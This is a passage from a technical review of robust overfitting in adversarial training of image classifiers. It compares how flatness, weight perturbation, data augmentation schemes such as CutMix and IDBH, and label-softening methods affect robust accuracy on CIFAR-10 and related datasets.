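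The two strongest predictors were the loss on attacked training images, with a correlation of −0.78, and the probability margin on the same images, with a correlation of 0.79. The probability margin is how far the predicted probability of the correct class exceeds that of the most likely wrong class. Both correlations are less informative than they seem because no network in the collection had more than 65% robust test accuracy. Any network that fits its attacked training images almost perfectly must therefore have a large gap.

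A more useful predictor has to work among networks that fit their training images equally well. Among such networks, the best predictor was the size of the loss gradient with respect to the clean input image, which had a correlation of −0.35 with the gap. The relationship also held across more than 100 published models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Larger gradients went with smaller gaps, which is surprising because some earlier researchers had proposed penalizing large input gradients to improve robustness.

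The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because their main results concern different quantities. Stutz and colleagues' correlation of 0.85 is with robust test loss, not with the gap. Kim and colleagues also found that networks with greater average-case flatness had higher robust test accuracy, with a correlation of −0.42 between the loss increase and accuracy. Their networks were also far more varied, combining three architectures with different batch sizes, training methods and attack strengths, whereas Stutz and colleagues mostly altered one baseline. Flatness is a fair guide to which version of a given network is more robust, but it predicts the gap poorly across networks trained in different ways.

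### Flatness as a cause

Flatness and robustness could be correlated without either causing the other. For example, overconfidence might produce the correlation, since a network with very large outputs has a high loss on the test images it gets wrong, and small changes to its weights can change that loss a lot. In Stutz and colleagues' experiments, label smoothing, which discourages confident predictions, nearly halved the average-case increase in loss but lowered robust test error by only 1.6 points.

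Experiments that alter flatness directly are better evidence, and AWP is the main one. But AWP also keeps the network from fitting its training images closely, which alone could reduce overfitting. Wu and colleagues tried random weight perturbations in place of adversarial ones. These flattened the loss only when they were at least 0.6 times as large as the weights. At a ratio of 1, the loss was about as flat as with AWP at a ratio of 0.005, but robust test accuracy was lower than with no weight perturbation because the network could no longer learn the training set well. Early stopping gave the flattest loss of the methods they compared, but not the highest robustness. They conclude that flatness improves test robustness only if robust training accuracy is also high.

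They also give a theoretical argument, a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the expected test error of a network whose weights have received random noise u. For n training images and a small failure probability p, and with r(θ) for the robust training error, it has the form

$$\text{robust test error} \;\le\; r(\theta) + \big(\mathbb{E}_u[r(\theta+u)] - r(\theta)\big) + 4\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\big(\mathrm{KL} + \ln\tfrac{2n}{p}\big)}$$

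The middle term is average-case flatness, measured in errors instead of loss. The KL term grows as the noise gets smaller relative to the weights. Wu and colleagues treat the last term as a constant and conclude that flatness controls the gap. But for a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, KL is about 22 million if the noise is half as long as the weight vector. With 50,000 training images, the last term is then about 84, while an error rate can't exceed 1. The bound therefore guarantees nothing about the networks that methods such as AWP produce, though it does give a reason to try those methods.

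## Data augmentation

Data augmentation changes the training images at random, whereas weight decay, averaging and adversarial weight perturbation act on the network's weights. The network rarely trains on the same image twice, which makes memorizing individual images harder. Augmentation is a standard way to improve ordinary image classifiers, but researchers disagreed for several years about its value in adversarial training. Rice and colleagues found that cutout and mixup added nothing to early stopping, and Wu and colleagues got the same result. Gowal and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nothing beyond random cropping helped. A year later, *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, which Gowal co-wrote, reported gains of about three points from combining such techniques with weight averaging. Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, claimed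 that a well-designed augmentation also works without averaging.

### How an augmented image enters the attack

Padding-and-cropping is the default augmentation for CIFAR-10. It pads each side of a 32 × 32 image with four black pixels, then cuts a random 32 × 32 square from the result. This shifts the picture by up to four pixels in each direction, which gives 81 possible versions, or 162 if the trainer also flips half the images left to right. Most adversarial training on CIFAR-10 already includes padding-and-cropping, so the early negative results mean that other augmentations gave no benefit beyond that of cropping.

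Cutout blanks out a square, and mixup blends two whole images. CutMix combines the two ideas by pasting a rectangle from one image into another:

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_1 + (1-M) \odot x_2, \qquad \tilde{L} = (1-a)\,L(\theta, \tilde{x}+\delta, y_1) + a\,L(\theta, \tilde{x}+\delta, y_2)$$

The mask M is 0 inside the rectangle and 1 elsewhere, ⊙ multiplies the images pixel by pixel, and a is the share of the area that comes from the second image. If a 16 × 16 patch of a dog covers part of a 32 × 32 picture of a cat, then a = 0.25, and the network should assign 75% probability to "cat" and 25% to "dog".

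In adversarial training, the trainer applies the random transformation T first and then attacks the transformed image:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, T(x)+\delta,\, y)$$

Rebuffi and colleagues found that augmenting after the attack works significantly worse because the augmentation destroys part of the perturbation. If PGD attacks an image and cutout then blanks a 16 × 16 square, a quarter of the perturbation disappears. PGD computed the rest for the complete image, which the network never trains on. When the attack comes second, it can use the full budget on every pixel, including the blank ones.

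### CutMix with averaged weights

Rebuffi and colleagues reasoned that weight averaging acts like an ensemble of checkpoints from the same training run. An ensemble works best when its members are equally accurate but make different mistakes. With cropping alone, robust overfitting lowers the robust accuracy of later checkpoints. An augmentation that kept robust accuracy stable should therefore make averaging more useful, even if it didn't improve any single checkpoint.

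Each network was trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs, with the learning rate reduced tenfold two-thirds of the way through. Without averaging, robust accuracy fell late in training with cropping and cutout but stayed level with mixup and CutMix. Mixup's best checkpoint was clearly worse than those of the other methods. With averaging, the CutMix network's robust accuracy kept rising until the end of training.

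The checkpoints also made different mistakes. Rebuffi and colleagues compared three checkpoints from one CutMix run that had about the same robust accuracy. Of the 10,000 attacked test images, each checkpoint misclassified an average of 888 that the other two both classified correctly. They also averaged the predictions of separately trained networks. Two CutMix networks reached 56.35% robust accuracy, 3.8 points more than one alone. Two networks trained with cropping reached 55.69%, 1.3 points above the paper's figure for a single network. That figure appears to include weight averaging, but even without it the gain would be only 2.0 points.

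The step from ensembles to averaged weights is less well supported. Averaging weights is equivalent to averaging predictions only if the predictions change linearly with the weights. Rebuffi and colleagues rely on the observation that adversarially trained networks tend to be locally linear in their inputs, but this step requires them to be linear in their weights.

The table gives their main results in per cent, all with weight averaging and perturbations of up to 8/255. They used 1,024 validation images to choose checkpoints, then tested those checkpoints with two of AutoAttack's gradient attacks and the MultiTargeted attack. For the networks they also tested with the full AutoAttack, the two results differed by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

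| Network | Clean, cropping | Clean, CutMix | Robust, cropping | Robust, CutMix | Robust gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.12 | 80.57 | 50.52 | 52.28 | 1.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 84.68 | 83.35 | 52.52 | 54.80 | 2.3 |
| WRN-28-10 | 84.32 | 86.09 | 54.44 | 57.50 | 3.1 |
| WRN-34-10 | 84.89 | 86.18 | 55.13 | 58.09 | 3.0 |
| WRN-34-20 | 85.80 | 87.80 | 55.69 | 59.25 | 3.6 |
| WRN-70-16 | 86.02 | 87.25 | 57.17 | 60.07 | 2.9 |

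Another table in the paper lists the WRN-70-16 baseline as 57.14%. CutMix improved robust accuracy on every network but lowered clean accuracy on the two smaller ones. Under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 128/255, it raised the WRN-28-10's robust accuracy from 72.56% to 76.12%. The gain was 2.0 points on Tiny ImageNet but only 0.5 on SVHN. Rebuffi and colleagues expected little improvement on SVHN because its images often show several digits, and a pasted patch can easily make them confusing.

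They also trained a WRN-28-10 without augmentation, which shows how much cropping contributes. The CutMix figure without averaging follows from their comparison between one network and two.

| Augmentation | Robust accuracy without averaging | With averaging | Gain from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27 | 49.74 | 7.5 |
| Padding-and-cropping | 53.66 | 54.44 | 0.8 |
| CutMix | about 52.5 | 57.50 | about 5.0 |

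Cropping helped more than moving from cropping to CutMix, both with and without averaging. It added 11.4 points without averaging and 4.7 with it. CutMix was three points better than cropping when averaging was used, but slightly worse without averaging, a result that agrees with the earlier studies.

The first row doesn't fit the hypothesis, however, because averaging most helped the network without augmentation, which should overfit most. This may be because overfitting starts so early that the best checkpoint comes from the period of high learning rates, when the weights are still fluctuating and averaging removes a lot of noise. Averaging can apparently help a great deal for reasons other than the one Rebuffi and colleagues propose.

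Their experiment with the averaging rate supports the hypothesis more directly. A higher decay rate τ makes the average reach further back in training. With CutMix, robust accuracy rose with every increase in τ. With cropping, it peaked at τ = 0.9925 and then fell, because a longer average included more overfitted weights. At their batch size of 512, an epoch has fewer than 100 steps, so the average age of the weights is about 1.4 epochs at τ = 0.9925 and ten epochs at τ = 0.999.

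The main comparison slightly favours CutMix because both methods used τ = 0.999, which is too high for cropping. The gain would be somewhat smaller than 3.1 points if each method used its best τ. Rebuffi and colleagues also trained only two networks per setting and reported the one that did better on the validation images. But the gain appears in all six architectures, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

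### Why mixup did worse

With averaging, mixup reached 55.62%, only about a percentage point more than cropping. Robust accuracy fell as the mixing parameter α increased. The best value was 0.2, which makes most blends look almost like one of the two original images. Cutout and CutMix worked best with large windows of 20 × 20 pixels, about 39% of the image.

Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that augmentations for adversarial training need to preserve low-level features such as edges and texture. Mixup weakens these features across the whole image. An even blend of two images halves the contrast of every edge but leaves the attacker's budget unchanged, so the attacker can hide edges more easily. Mixup with a large α therefore prevents overfitting but causes underfitting, as in the experiments of Rice and colleagues. CutMix keeps each region at full contrast and removes information only by covering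 parts of the image.

For further evidence, they examined RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen transformations from a fixed list. They trained networks with one transformation at a time and compared each with the median. Inverting the colours lowered robust accuracy by five to seven points, depending on the strength setting. Posterize, which reduces the number of colour levels, lowered it by up to four points. Solarize, which inverts only the brighter values, lowered it by two points at one setting and had no effect at the other. Removing these three transformations raised RandAugment's robust accuracy from 55.46% to 56.51%, and adding CutMix raised it to 58.09%. The explanation based on low-level features fits Posterize better than colour inversion, which leaves every edge in place. To account for inversion, low-level features would have to include colour as well.

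### Hardness and diversity

Li and Spratling looked for properties that would predict whether an augmentation helps. The first is hardness, which they define as

$$\text{hardness} = \frac{\text{robust accuracy on the original test images}}{\text{robust accuracy on the augmented test images}}$$

for a network that had adversarial training without augmentation. Their reference network, a narrow WRN-34-1, had 46.93% robust accuracy on the original images under PGD with 50 steps. Rotating the images by 15 degrees lowered this to about 30%, so that rotation has a hardness of 46.93/30 ≈ 1.56. Blanking out an 11 × 11 square is about equally hard.

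They then trained networks with twelve transformations, most of them at seven levels of hardness. Harder augmentation generally reduced the drop between the best and final checkpoints. Up to a point, it also raised final robust accuracy by reducing overfitting, though clean accuracy usually began to fall. Beyond that point, the network could no longer fit the augmented images well, and both kinds of accuracy fell even though overfitting kept shrinking.

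The measure has exceptions. Removing nearly all colour from the test images made them harder to classify under attack, but training on such images was no better than training without augmentation. Shifting the images further also had no consistent effect. Li and Spratling acknowledge this defect in their definition.

The second property is diversity, the amount of variation in what an augmentation does. They varied it in three ways while keeping hardness about the same:

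- In the first experiment, each image received one transformation from a pool of up to ten. With a larger pool, the drop was smaller, and final robust accuracy and clean accuracy were higher.
- In the second, cutout removed either the same square throughout training or a square of the same size at a random position. The random position greatly reduced the drop and raised both accuracies.
- In the third, the strength of a transformation varied around a fixed average. This improved clean accuracy for almost all transformations, but it improved robust accuracy only for cutout, rotation and a new form of cropping.

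In these experiments, increasing diversity did no harm, but increasing hardness helped only up to a limit. This difference makes sense if robust overfitting involves memorizing particular images. A transformation that always does the same thing replaces each image with another fixed image that the network can also memorize, while a varied transformation keeps producing new ones. Earlier researchers had recommended increasing both hardness and diversity in ordinary training, which may be one reason why augmentations designed for it transferred poorly to adversarial training.

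### Cropshift and the combined scheme

Cropshift, the new form of cropping, chooses separately which part of the picture to remove and where to place the rest. In padding-and-cropping, the part removed determines where the rest goes. For example, moving the picture three pixels to the left removes its three leftmost columns and leaves a black strip on the right. At strength N, Cropshift removes a total of N rows and columns from the four sides and places the remaining rectangle at a random position in a black frame. With N = 8, it might remove three columns and five rows and place the remaining 29 × 27 rectangle anywhere it fits. This produces more varied images, and N controls how much of the picture is lost, whereas a padding of four pixels can remove anything from nothing to four rows and four columns.

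Li and Spratling combined Cropshift with other transformations in a scheme they call IDBH, for "improved diversity and balanced hardness". It has four steps, each with its own probability:

1. Flip the image left to right.
2. Apply Cropshift with a random strength.
3. Apply one random change of colour or shape, such as a change in contrast or a small rotation.
4. Erase a random rectangle.

They tuned the strengths and probabilities together, choosing from 80 combinations. This accounts for most of the added compute because each combination requires its own adversarial training run, although a trainer can skip those that are obviously too hard. The transformations themselves take little compute compared with PGD.

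The table gives AutoAttack accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 for a PreAct ResNet-18, a close relative of the ResNet-18, averaged over three runs. The strong version of IDBH always erases a rectangle of the image, and the weak version does so half the time. AutoAugment applies transformations that an automatic search selected for ordinary training. Here it is combined with cropping, flipping and cutout.

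| Augmentation | Best | Final | Best, averaged weights | Final, averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping and flipping | 48.21 | 42.46 | 49.18 | 42.93 |
| Cutout | 49.18 | 47.75 | 50.18 | 48.76 |
| CutMix | 49.73 | 48.09 | 50.57 | 47.50 |
| AutoAugment | 49.15 | 48.71 | 49.53 | 49.59 |
| IDBH, weak | 50.34 | 48.94 | 51.73 | 49.88 |
| IDBH, strong | 50.74 | 49.99 | 51.49 | 50.77 |

Strong IDBH raised the best robust accuracy by 2.5 points and cut the drop between the best and final checkpoints from 5.7 points to 0.8. Even its final checkpoint was 1.8 points more robust than the best checkpoint with cropping. Clean accuracy at the best checkpoint also rose, from 82.50% to 83.96%. When Li and Spratling replaced Cropshift with ordinary padding-and-cropping and retuned the scheme, the best robust accuracy fell by 0.6 points, so Cropshift accounts for only part of the gain.

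On a WRN-34-10, strong IDBH raised the best accuracy from 53.42% to 55.83%, though Li and Spratling hadn't tuned it for that network. On SVHN, where they tuned it separately, the best accuracy rose from 47.48% to 54.56% and the final accuracy from 40.86% to 54.09%. The SVHN baseline used no augmentation, so any reasonable augmentation might have produced some of that gain. Li and Spratling selected the best checkpoints on the test images, which slightly inflates all the "best" figures, including the baseline's.

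These results support the claim that augmentation can help by itself. They agree less well with Rebuffi and colleagues' explanation for CutMix. Averaging raised the best accuracy by 0.8 points with CutMix and 1.0 with cropping, so it did not help CutMix more than it helped cropping. The averaged CutMix network also lost three points by the end of training.

The settings may explain the difference. Li and Spratling used a smaller network, PGD training instead of TRADES, and a CutMix parameter of 0.25, at which most patches cover either very little of the image or nearly all of it. Rebuffi and colleagues used a value of 1, which makes every patch area equally likely and so mixes the images much more. The milder mixing probably wasn't strong enough to keep robust accuracy steady.

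### Consistency and joint training

AutoAugment has produced especially contradictory results. Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, found that it nearly eliminated robust overfitting on a PreAct ResNet-18. They then added a consistency term to the loss. For each training image, they create two random versions, T₁(x) and T₂(x), attack each separately, and penalize differences between the two predictions:

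$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{2} L(\theta, T_i(x)+\delta_i, y) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}\big(f(T_1(x)+\delta_1)\,\big\|\,f(T_2(x)+\delta_2)\big)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the distance between two probability distributions. Tack and colleagues sharpen the predictions before comparing them. They argue that the wrong class predicted under attack carries information about the image. In 77% of successful attacks, that class was already the network's most likely alternative on the clean image. Matching the predictions on attacked versions raised robust accuracy under PGD with 100 steps from 55.2% to 56.4%, whereas matching them on unattacked versions lowered it to 53.1%.

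The complete method raised final AutoAttack accuracy from 40.43% to 48.57% and best accuracy from 47.63% to 49.05%. Attacking two versions of each image doubles the training computation, but Tack and colleagues report almost the same robust accuracy with half as many training steps.

Most of the gain seems to come from AutoAugment. Under the 100-step PGD attack, final robust accuracy rose from 44.9% for the baseline, which used only cropping and flipping, to 55.2% with AutoAugment and 56.4% with the consistency term as well. Using the same training settings, Li and Spratling measured 48.71% under AutoAttack with AutoAugment alone, about the same as the full method. The consistency term may therefore add little robustness under AutoAttack, the stricter test, though clean accuracy was about two points higher with it.

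Li and Spratling also found that PGD greatly exaggerates the benefit of AutoAugment. Under AutoAttack, the final AutoAugment checkpoint was only 0.5 points better than the best checkpoint with cropping. They suspect that researchers disagree about AutoAugment partly because the original version includes cutout, which some later experiments may have left out.

Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022), in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, found that AutoAugment reduced robust accuracy. It fell from 50.00% to 48.11% on a ResNet-18 and from 55.58% to 53.99% on a WRN-34-10, with almost no change in clean accuracy. Their training method already included weight smoothing, which may have left less overfitting for the augmentation to prevent. To explain the loss, they use a bound from the theory of domain adaptation:

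$$\text{test error} \;\le\; \text{error on augmented images} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{distance} + \lambda$$

The distance is between the distributions of augmented and original images, and λ is the lowest total error that a single network of the given kind could achieve on both. More varied training images can reduce the first term by limiting overfitting, but they also increase the distance. A small network has a larger λ because it can't fit both distributions well. Addepalli and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes both problems worse, because the task needs more capacity and because attacks operate on pixels, where a heavily augmented image differs a lot from the original even if a person sees the same object.

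Their remedy, DAJAT, trains on three versions of each image: a simple one made with cropping and flipping, and two complex ones made with AutoAugment. The network uses the same convolutional weights for all three but keeps separate batch normalization parameters and statistics for simple and complex images. At test time it uses those for simple images, which match the unaltered test images. A consistency term again penalizes differences between the predictions for the three versions.

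Attacking three versions of each image would triple the attack computation, so Addepalli and colleagues use two attack steps per version instead of ten, for a total of six per original image. They keep the short attack from failing by gradually increasing the perturbation budget and averaging the weights. They report better robustness and much better clean accuracy than existing methods, with less computation than TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation. However, the full method changes the attack, the normalization and the loss as well as the images, so its success isn't evidence that AutoAugment works alone.

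### Augmentation without adversarial training

Eghbalzadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, object that researchers almost always test new augmentations together with older ones such as cropping, flipping and rotation. They therefore trained ResNet-18s with cutout, mixup, CutMix and two other recent methods, each alone and with the older augmentations. They also varied the share of images each method altered, from 10% to 100%.

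Networks trained with mixup or CutMix alone were considerably less robust than networks trained without augmentation, and those trained with cutout alone were slightly less robust. When combined with the older augmentations, all the methods made the networks more robust than no augmentation did. The share of augmented images also had a large effect, especially for mixup and CutMix. Eghbalzadeh and colleagues conclude that the older augmentations produced much of the improvement that others had credited to the new ones.

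They also looked for a cause by finding each augmented image's nearest neighbour among other augmented images, images containing mainly "robust" features, and images containing mainly "non-robust" features, which predict the label but mean nothing to a person. For CutMix alone, 54% of the nearest neighbours were in the non-robust set, compared with 16% when they added the older augmentations. But CutMix also had the highest share in the robust set, at 30%, so these figures may partly reflect how little CutMix images resemble one another.

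The study doesn't directly contradict the results above, because its networks weren't adversarially trained. An augmentation might make an ordinarily trained network easier to attack and still reduce overfitting in an adversarially trained one. The main comparisons also use a budget of 1/255, because at the usual 8/255 the attack on these networks succeeded on more than 99% of CIFAR-10 images.

The general warning still applies to adversarial training. In Rebuffi and colleagues' experiments, cropping contributed more than CutMix. A direct test would be to train a network adversarially with CutMix but without cropping or flipping.

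### Why early and later results differ

One reason is the choice of checkpoints. The table shows how many points each augmentation gained over cropping and flipping in Li and Spratling's PreAct ResNet-18 results without weight averaging.

| Augmentation | Best against best | Final against baseline's best | Final against final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | +1.0 | −0.5 | +5.3 |
| CutMix | +1.5 | −0.1 | +5.6 |
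| AutoAugment | +0.9 | +0.5 | +6.3 |
| IDBH, strong | +2.5 | +1.8 | +7.5 |

The same cutout runs can therefore support a claim of a large improvement, a small one, or none. Rice and colleagues asked whether cutout and mixup could replace early stopping, which is the comparison in the middle column, and cutout and CutMix still cannot. They also compared best checkpoints and found almost no gain. Li and Spratling's one-point gain for cutout conflicts only mildly with that result, since the baseline's best accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.6 points across runs.

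Weight averaging is another reason the two papers' results differ. Rice and colleagues evaluated individual checkpoints. Rebuffi and colleagues confirmed that CutMix did no better than cropping when evaluated that way, and found that it did better only when they averaged the weights.

Network capacity determines how strong an augmentation should be. Li and Spratling found that the best cutout square was 20 × 20 pixels for the PreAct ResNet-18 but only 8 × 8 for the much narrower WRN-34-1. AutoAugment, at its standard strength, raised the best robust accuracy of the PreAct ResNet-18 by 0.9 points but lowered that of the WRN-34-1 by 2.5. The best version of IDBH for the WRN-34-1 used weaker cropping and no erasing, and it gained 1.0 points. Rice and colleagues tested augmentations on a fairly small network, where the useful range of strengths is narrower. With many additional training images,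 CutMix also helps less, and in smaller networks its benefit disappears.

Even a well-tuned augmentation doesn't always stop robust accuracy from falling during training. On the WRN-34-10, robust accuracy with strong IDBH fell from 55.83% to 54.01% by the end of training. Combining weak IDBH with adversarial weight perturbation gave 57.88% at best and 57.68% at the end, compared with 54.04% for weight perturbation alone in Wu and colleagues' experiments. The two methods seem to prevent partly different kinds of overfitting.

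## What goes wrong late in training

Augmentation and adversarial weight perturbation both reduce the late fall in robust test accuracy, but their success doesn't show what causes it. Different researchers have blamed labels that don't suit attacked images, images the network has already learned, an attack that grows too weak, and the sudden advantage a lower learning rate gives the network over the attack. They have not agreed, and the survey of earlier work in *Does Order Matter* (2026) still lists several explanations. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because weight decay, dropout or augmentation should help only to the extent that it interferes with that cause.

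### Memorized labels

A standard "one-hot" training label gives the correct class a probability of 100% and every other class zero. If a photograph of a cat looks slightly like a dog, an attack may make it look much more like one to the network, but the loss is still lowest when the network is certain it is a cat. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* that one-hot labels are in effect noisy for such images, even when the original labels are correct, and that robust overfitting begins when the network memorizes these noisy labels.

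They first tested whether a WRN-28-10 could memorize attacked CIFAR-10 images after every label was replaced with a random one, using a perturbation budget of 8/255. With the true labels, PGD training and TRADES had both reached almost 100% robust accuracy on the training set. With random labels, TRADES still did, but PGD training failed to converge, and changing the architecture, optimizer, budget or number of attack steps didn't help.

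The network therefore has enough capacity to memorize random labels under attack, and the difficulty for PGD training lies in the optimization. Write L for the loss on a clean image and J for the loss on the same image after the worst permitted perturbation. If the weight gradient of L changes by at most K per unit of perturbation, then for any two settings of the weights

$$\|\nabla J(\theta_1) - \nabla J(\theta_2)\| \;\le\; \|\nabla L(\theta_1) - \nabla L(\theta_2)\| + 2\varepsilon K$$

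Attacking the image can move the gradient by up to εK at each of the two weight settings, which accounts for the extra 2εK. Two nearly identical networks can have quite different worst-case perturbations, so the adversarial gradient can change abruptly even when the clean gradient hardly changes. TRADES avoids much of this instability because it includes the loss on clean images. With random labels, its clean training accuracy rose during the first 25 epochs but its robust training accuracy did not, so it memorized the clean images before the attacked ones. PGD training also memorized the random labels when Dong, Xu and colleagues added a clean loss and gradually phased it out.

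They also trained TRADES with several combinations of weight decay, dropout and data augmentation. No combination greatly affected the network's ability to memorize attacked images, with either true or random labels. This helps explain why Rice and colleagues gained so little from the usual remedies, though these may still slow memorization without preventing it.

The evidence that memorized labels cause robust overfitting is less direct. One piece of evidence is that robust overfitting did not occur at small perturbation budgets, where a one-hot label is more reasonable for every permitted version of an image, although *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes the effect at 2/255 as less pronounced, not absent. In a separate experiment, Dong, Xu and colleagues trained two networks from different random starting points and ranked the training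 images by their adversarial loss in each. Kendall's rank correlation between the rankings was 0.85, which means they ordered more than 90% of image pairs the same way. Difficulty is therefore largely a property of the images. But this doesn't show that the difficult images have unsuitable labels, or that learning them lowers robustness on other images.

### Softer labels and deliberate noise

The implied remedy is to stop the network from becoming certain about difficult images. Discarding them would waste training data, so Dong, Xu and colleagues use temporal ensembling, which compares the network's prediction for each attacked image with a running average of its predictions for the clean version. After every epoch they update the average p, and they add a penalty to the adversarial loss:

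$$p \leftarrow 0.9\,p + 0.1\,f(x), \qquad \text{loss} = L(\theta, x+\delta, y) + w\,\|f(x+\delta) - \hat p\|^2$$

Here f gives the predicted probabilities, p̂ is p rescaled to sum to 1, and w rises gradually to 30. Suppose the average gives the correct class a probability of 30% for a difficult image, and the network predicts the same under attack. Raising that prediction to 95% would lower the cross-entropy loss by about 1.15 but add a penalty of at least 30 × 0.65² ≈ 12.7. The penalty hardly matters for an easy image, whose average is already near 95%.

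The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, in per cent. Co-teaching trains two networks, and each selects images for the other by discarding those with a high loss. Self-adaptive training gradually replaces the labels with the network's averaged predictions. The self-distillation row shows the method of Chen and colleagues, which also averages the weights.

| Method | Best, AutoAttack | Final, AutoAttack | Drop | Final clean accuracy |
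|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 47.74 | 41.84 | 5.90 | 84.82 |
| Label smoothing | 49.02 | 44.39 | 4.63 | 85.16 |
| Co-teaching | 49.60 | 48.49 | 1.11 | 82.22 |
| Self-adaptive training | 50.21 | 49.73 | 0.48 | 81.86 |
| Self-distillation | 50.42 | 49.83 | 0.59 | 85.26 |
| Temporal ensembling | 50.59 | 49.62 | 0.97 | 82.79 |

Temporal ensembling removed most of the drop and raised the best accuracy by almost three points. It cut the drop from 5.4 points to 1.0 on CIFAR-100 and from 8.4 to 0.8 on SVHN. Dong, Xu and colleagues claim that it gives better robustness than the other methods, but that holds only for the best checkpoint. At the end of training, self-distillation and self-adaptive training were slightly ahead. All these differences between methods are within sampling error.

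Label smoothing, which softens every image's label by the same amount, removed little of the drop. Pang and colleagues found a similarly small benefit at the best checkpoint, where label smoothing raised a ResNet-18's AutoAttack accuracy from 48.51% to 49.24%. If only some labels are unsuitable, a uniform correction will be too weak for those images and unnecessary for the rest. The small benefit is therefore consistent with unsuitable labels causing the drop. However, temporal ensembling also slows every other change in the network's predictions, so its effect may not come only from correcting labels.

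Deliberately wrong labels also help, which seems at first to contradict the idea that label noise causes the trouble. *NoiLIn* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and flipped a random share of the labels either when crafting the attack or when updating the network. Flipping them for the attack lowered robustness. PGD raises the loss for whatever label it receives, so if a cat is labeled a dog, PGD makes the image less like a dog, and the network then trains on what is nearly a clean image.

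Flipping labels only for the weight update reduced robust overfitting, and final robustness rose with the share of flipped labels. Randomly changing a share q of the labels to one of the other nine classes gives the same average loss as a soft label of 1 − q for the correct class and q/9 for each of the others. At q = 0.3, these values are 0.7 and about 0.033. The random draws also matter because different labels are wrong in each epoch, so the network can't memorize the wrong ones. When Dong, Xu and colleagues instead corrupted some labels once, before training, the robust generalization gap grew with the share they corrupted.

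Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that adversarial training needs a label-noise rate of 40% or more, compared with 20% or less in ordinary training, but that rates above 30% destabilize the early epochs. Their method, NoiLIn, therefore starts with a lower rate and increases it when robust accuracy on a validation set falls. They report that NoiLIn substantially reduces robust overfitting in PGD training and TRADES. Added to TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation, it raised clean accuracy by 2.2 points without lowering AutoAttack accuracy.

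Overconfidence may do harm even if the labels are suitable. *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization* (Zhang, Backes and Zhang, 2023) compares the best and last checkpoints of a CIFAR-10 run. On attacked training images, the last checkpoint's predictions were concentrated on the correct class, while the best checkpoint's were more spread out and closer to its predictions on attacked test images. The proposed method moves the weights in the direction that most reduces the variance of the network's outputs on attacked images, then crafts new attacks on the adjusted network and trains on those. The paper's theorem covers one gradient step of a linear classifier on synthetic data, so it gives limited support for claims about deep networks. Also, a network that fits its training images more closely is bound to be more confident on them, whatever causes the loss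 of robustness on other images.

### Easy images or hard ones

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about which images cause robust overfitting. They trained PreAct ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with budgets from 0 to 10/255. At small budgets, robust overfitting did not occur, and most attacked training images had a small loss. At large budgets, it did occur, and the losses varied widely. The small-budget result that led Dong, Xu and colleagues to suspect the difficult images is therefore also compatible with the easy images being the cause.

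Yu and colleagues removed training images by loss while keeping the budget at 8/255. Robust test accuracy still declined substantially when they removed large-loss images, but not when they removed small-loss images. They then divided the small-loss images into those that already had a small loss before the learning rate reduction at epoch 100 and those whose loss became small afterwards. The decline came mainly from the second group. They suggest that as the network becomes more robust, the attack on some images becomes too weak for its budget, and further training on those images is harmful.

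The two removals were not symmetrical. Yu and colleagues removed small-loss images from the start of training, but removed large-loss images only from about epoch 100, to keep early training stable. Removing an image whenever its loss falls below a threshold also prevents the network from fitting any image much more closely than the threshold allows, so almost any theory that attributes overfitting to close fitting would predict less of it. Removing only large-loss images lets the network keep fitting the rest.

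The proposed remedy, minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT), keeps the small-loss images but raises their loss. One version multiplies each small loss ℓ by ℓ_min/ℓ, treating the factor as a constant when computing the gradient. With ℓ_min = 1.5, an image with a loss of 0.3 gets five times its usual gradient. This is meant to make the steps for small-loss images too large for the network to fit them closely. The other version applies an adversarial weight perturbation computed only from the small-loss images. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

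| Method | Best, PGD-20 | Final, PGD-20 | Best, AutoAttack | Final, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 52.29 | 44.43 | 47.99 | 42.08 |
| MLCAT, loss scaling | 56.90 | 56.87 | 28.12 | 26.93 |
| MLCAT, weight perturbation | 58.48 | 57.65 | 50.70 | 50.32 |

Loss scaling removed the drop, but under AutoAttack the network was far less robust than one trained with ordinary PGD. Yu and colleagues expected a weakness of this kind and used loss scaling mainly to test their explanation. It is weak evidence even for that, because it damaged the robustness it was supposed to preserve. Weight perturbation supports the explanation better. Lowering the loss of the small-loss images instead of raising it left the overfitting in place and reduced robustness. Raising the threshold above 1.5 also reduced robustness and could make training collapse.

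The "small loss" images that MLCAT acts on include many that few people would call easy. The threshold of 1.5 in cross-entropy loss corresponds to a probability of e^(−1.5), or 22%, for the correct class, so the network still misclassifies some images below it. On CIFAR-100 the threshold was 4.0, which corresponds to a probability of 1.8%, compared with 1% for guessing.

*On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) ranks training images by relative difficulty and still attributes the decline to fitting the hard ones. It proves, for linear models and a general class of nonlinear models, that training on hard instances gives worse generalization than training on easy ones, and that the difference grows with the perturbation budget.

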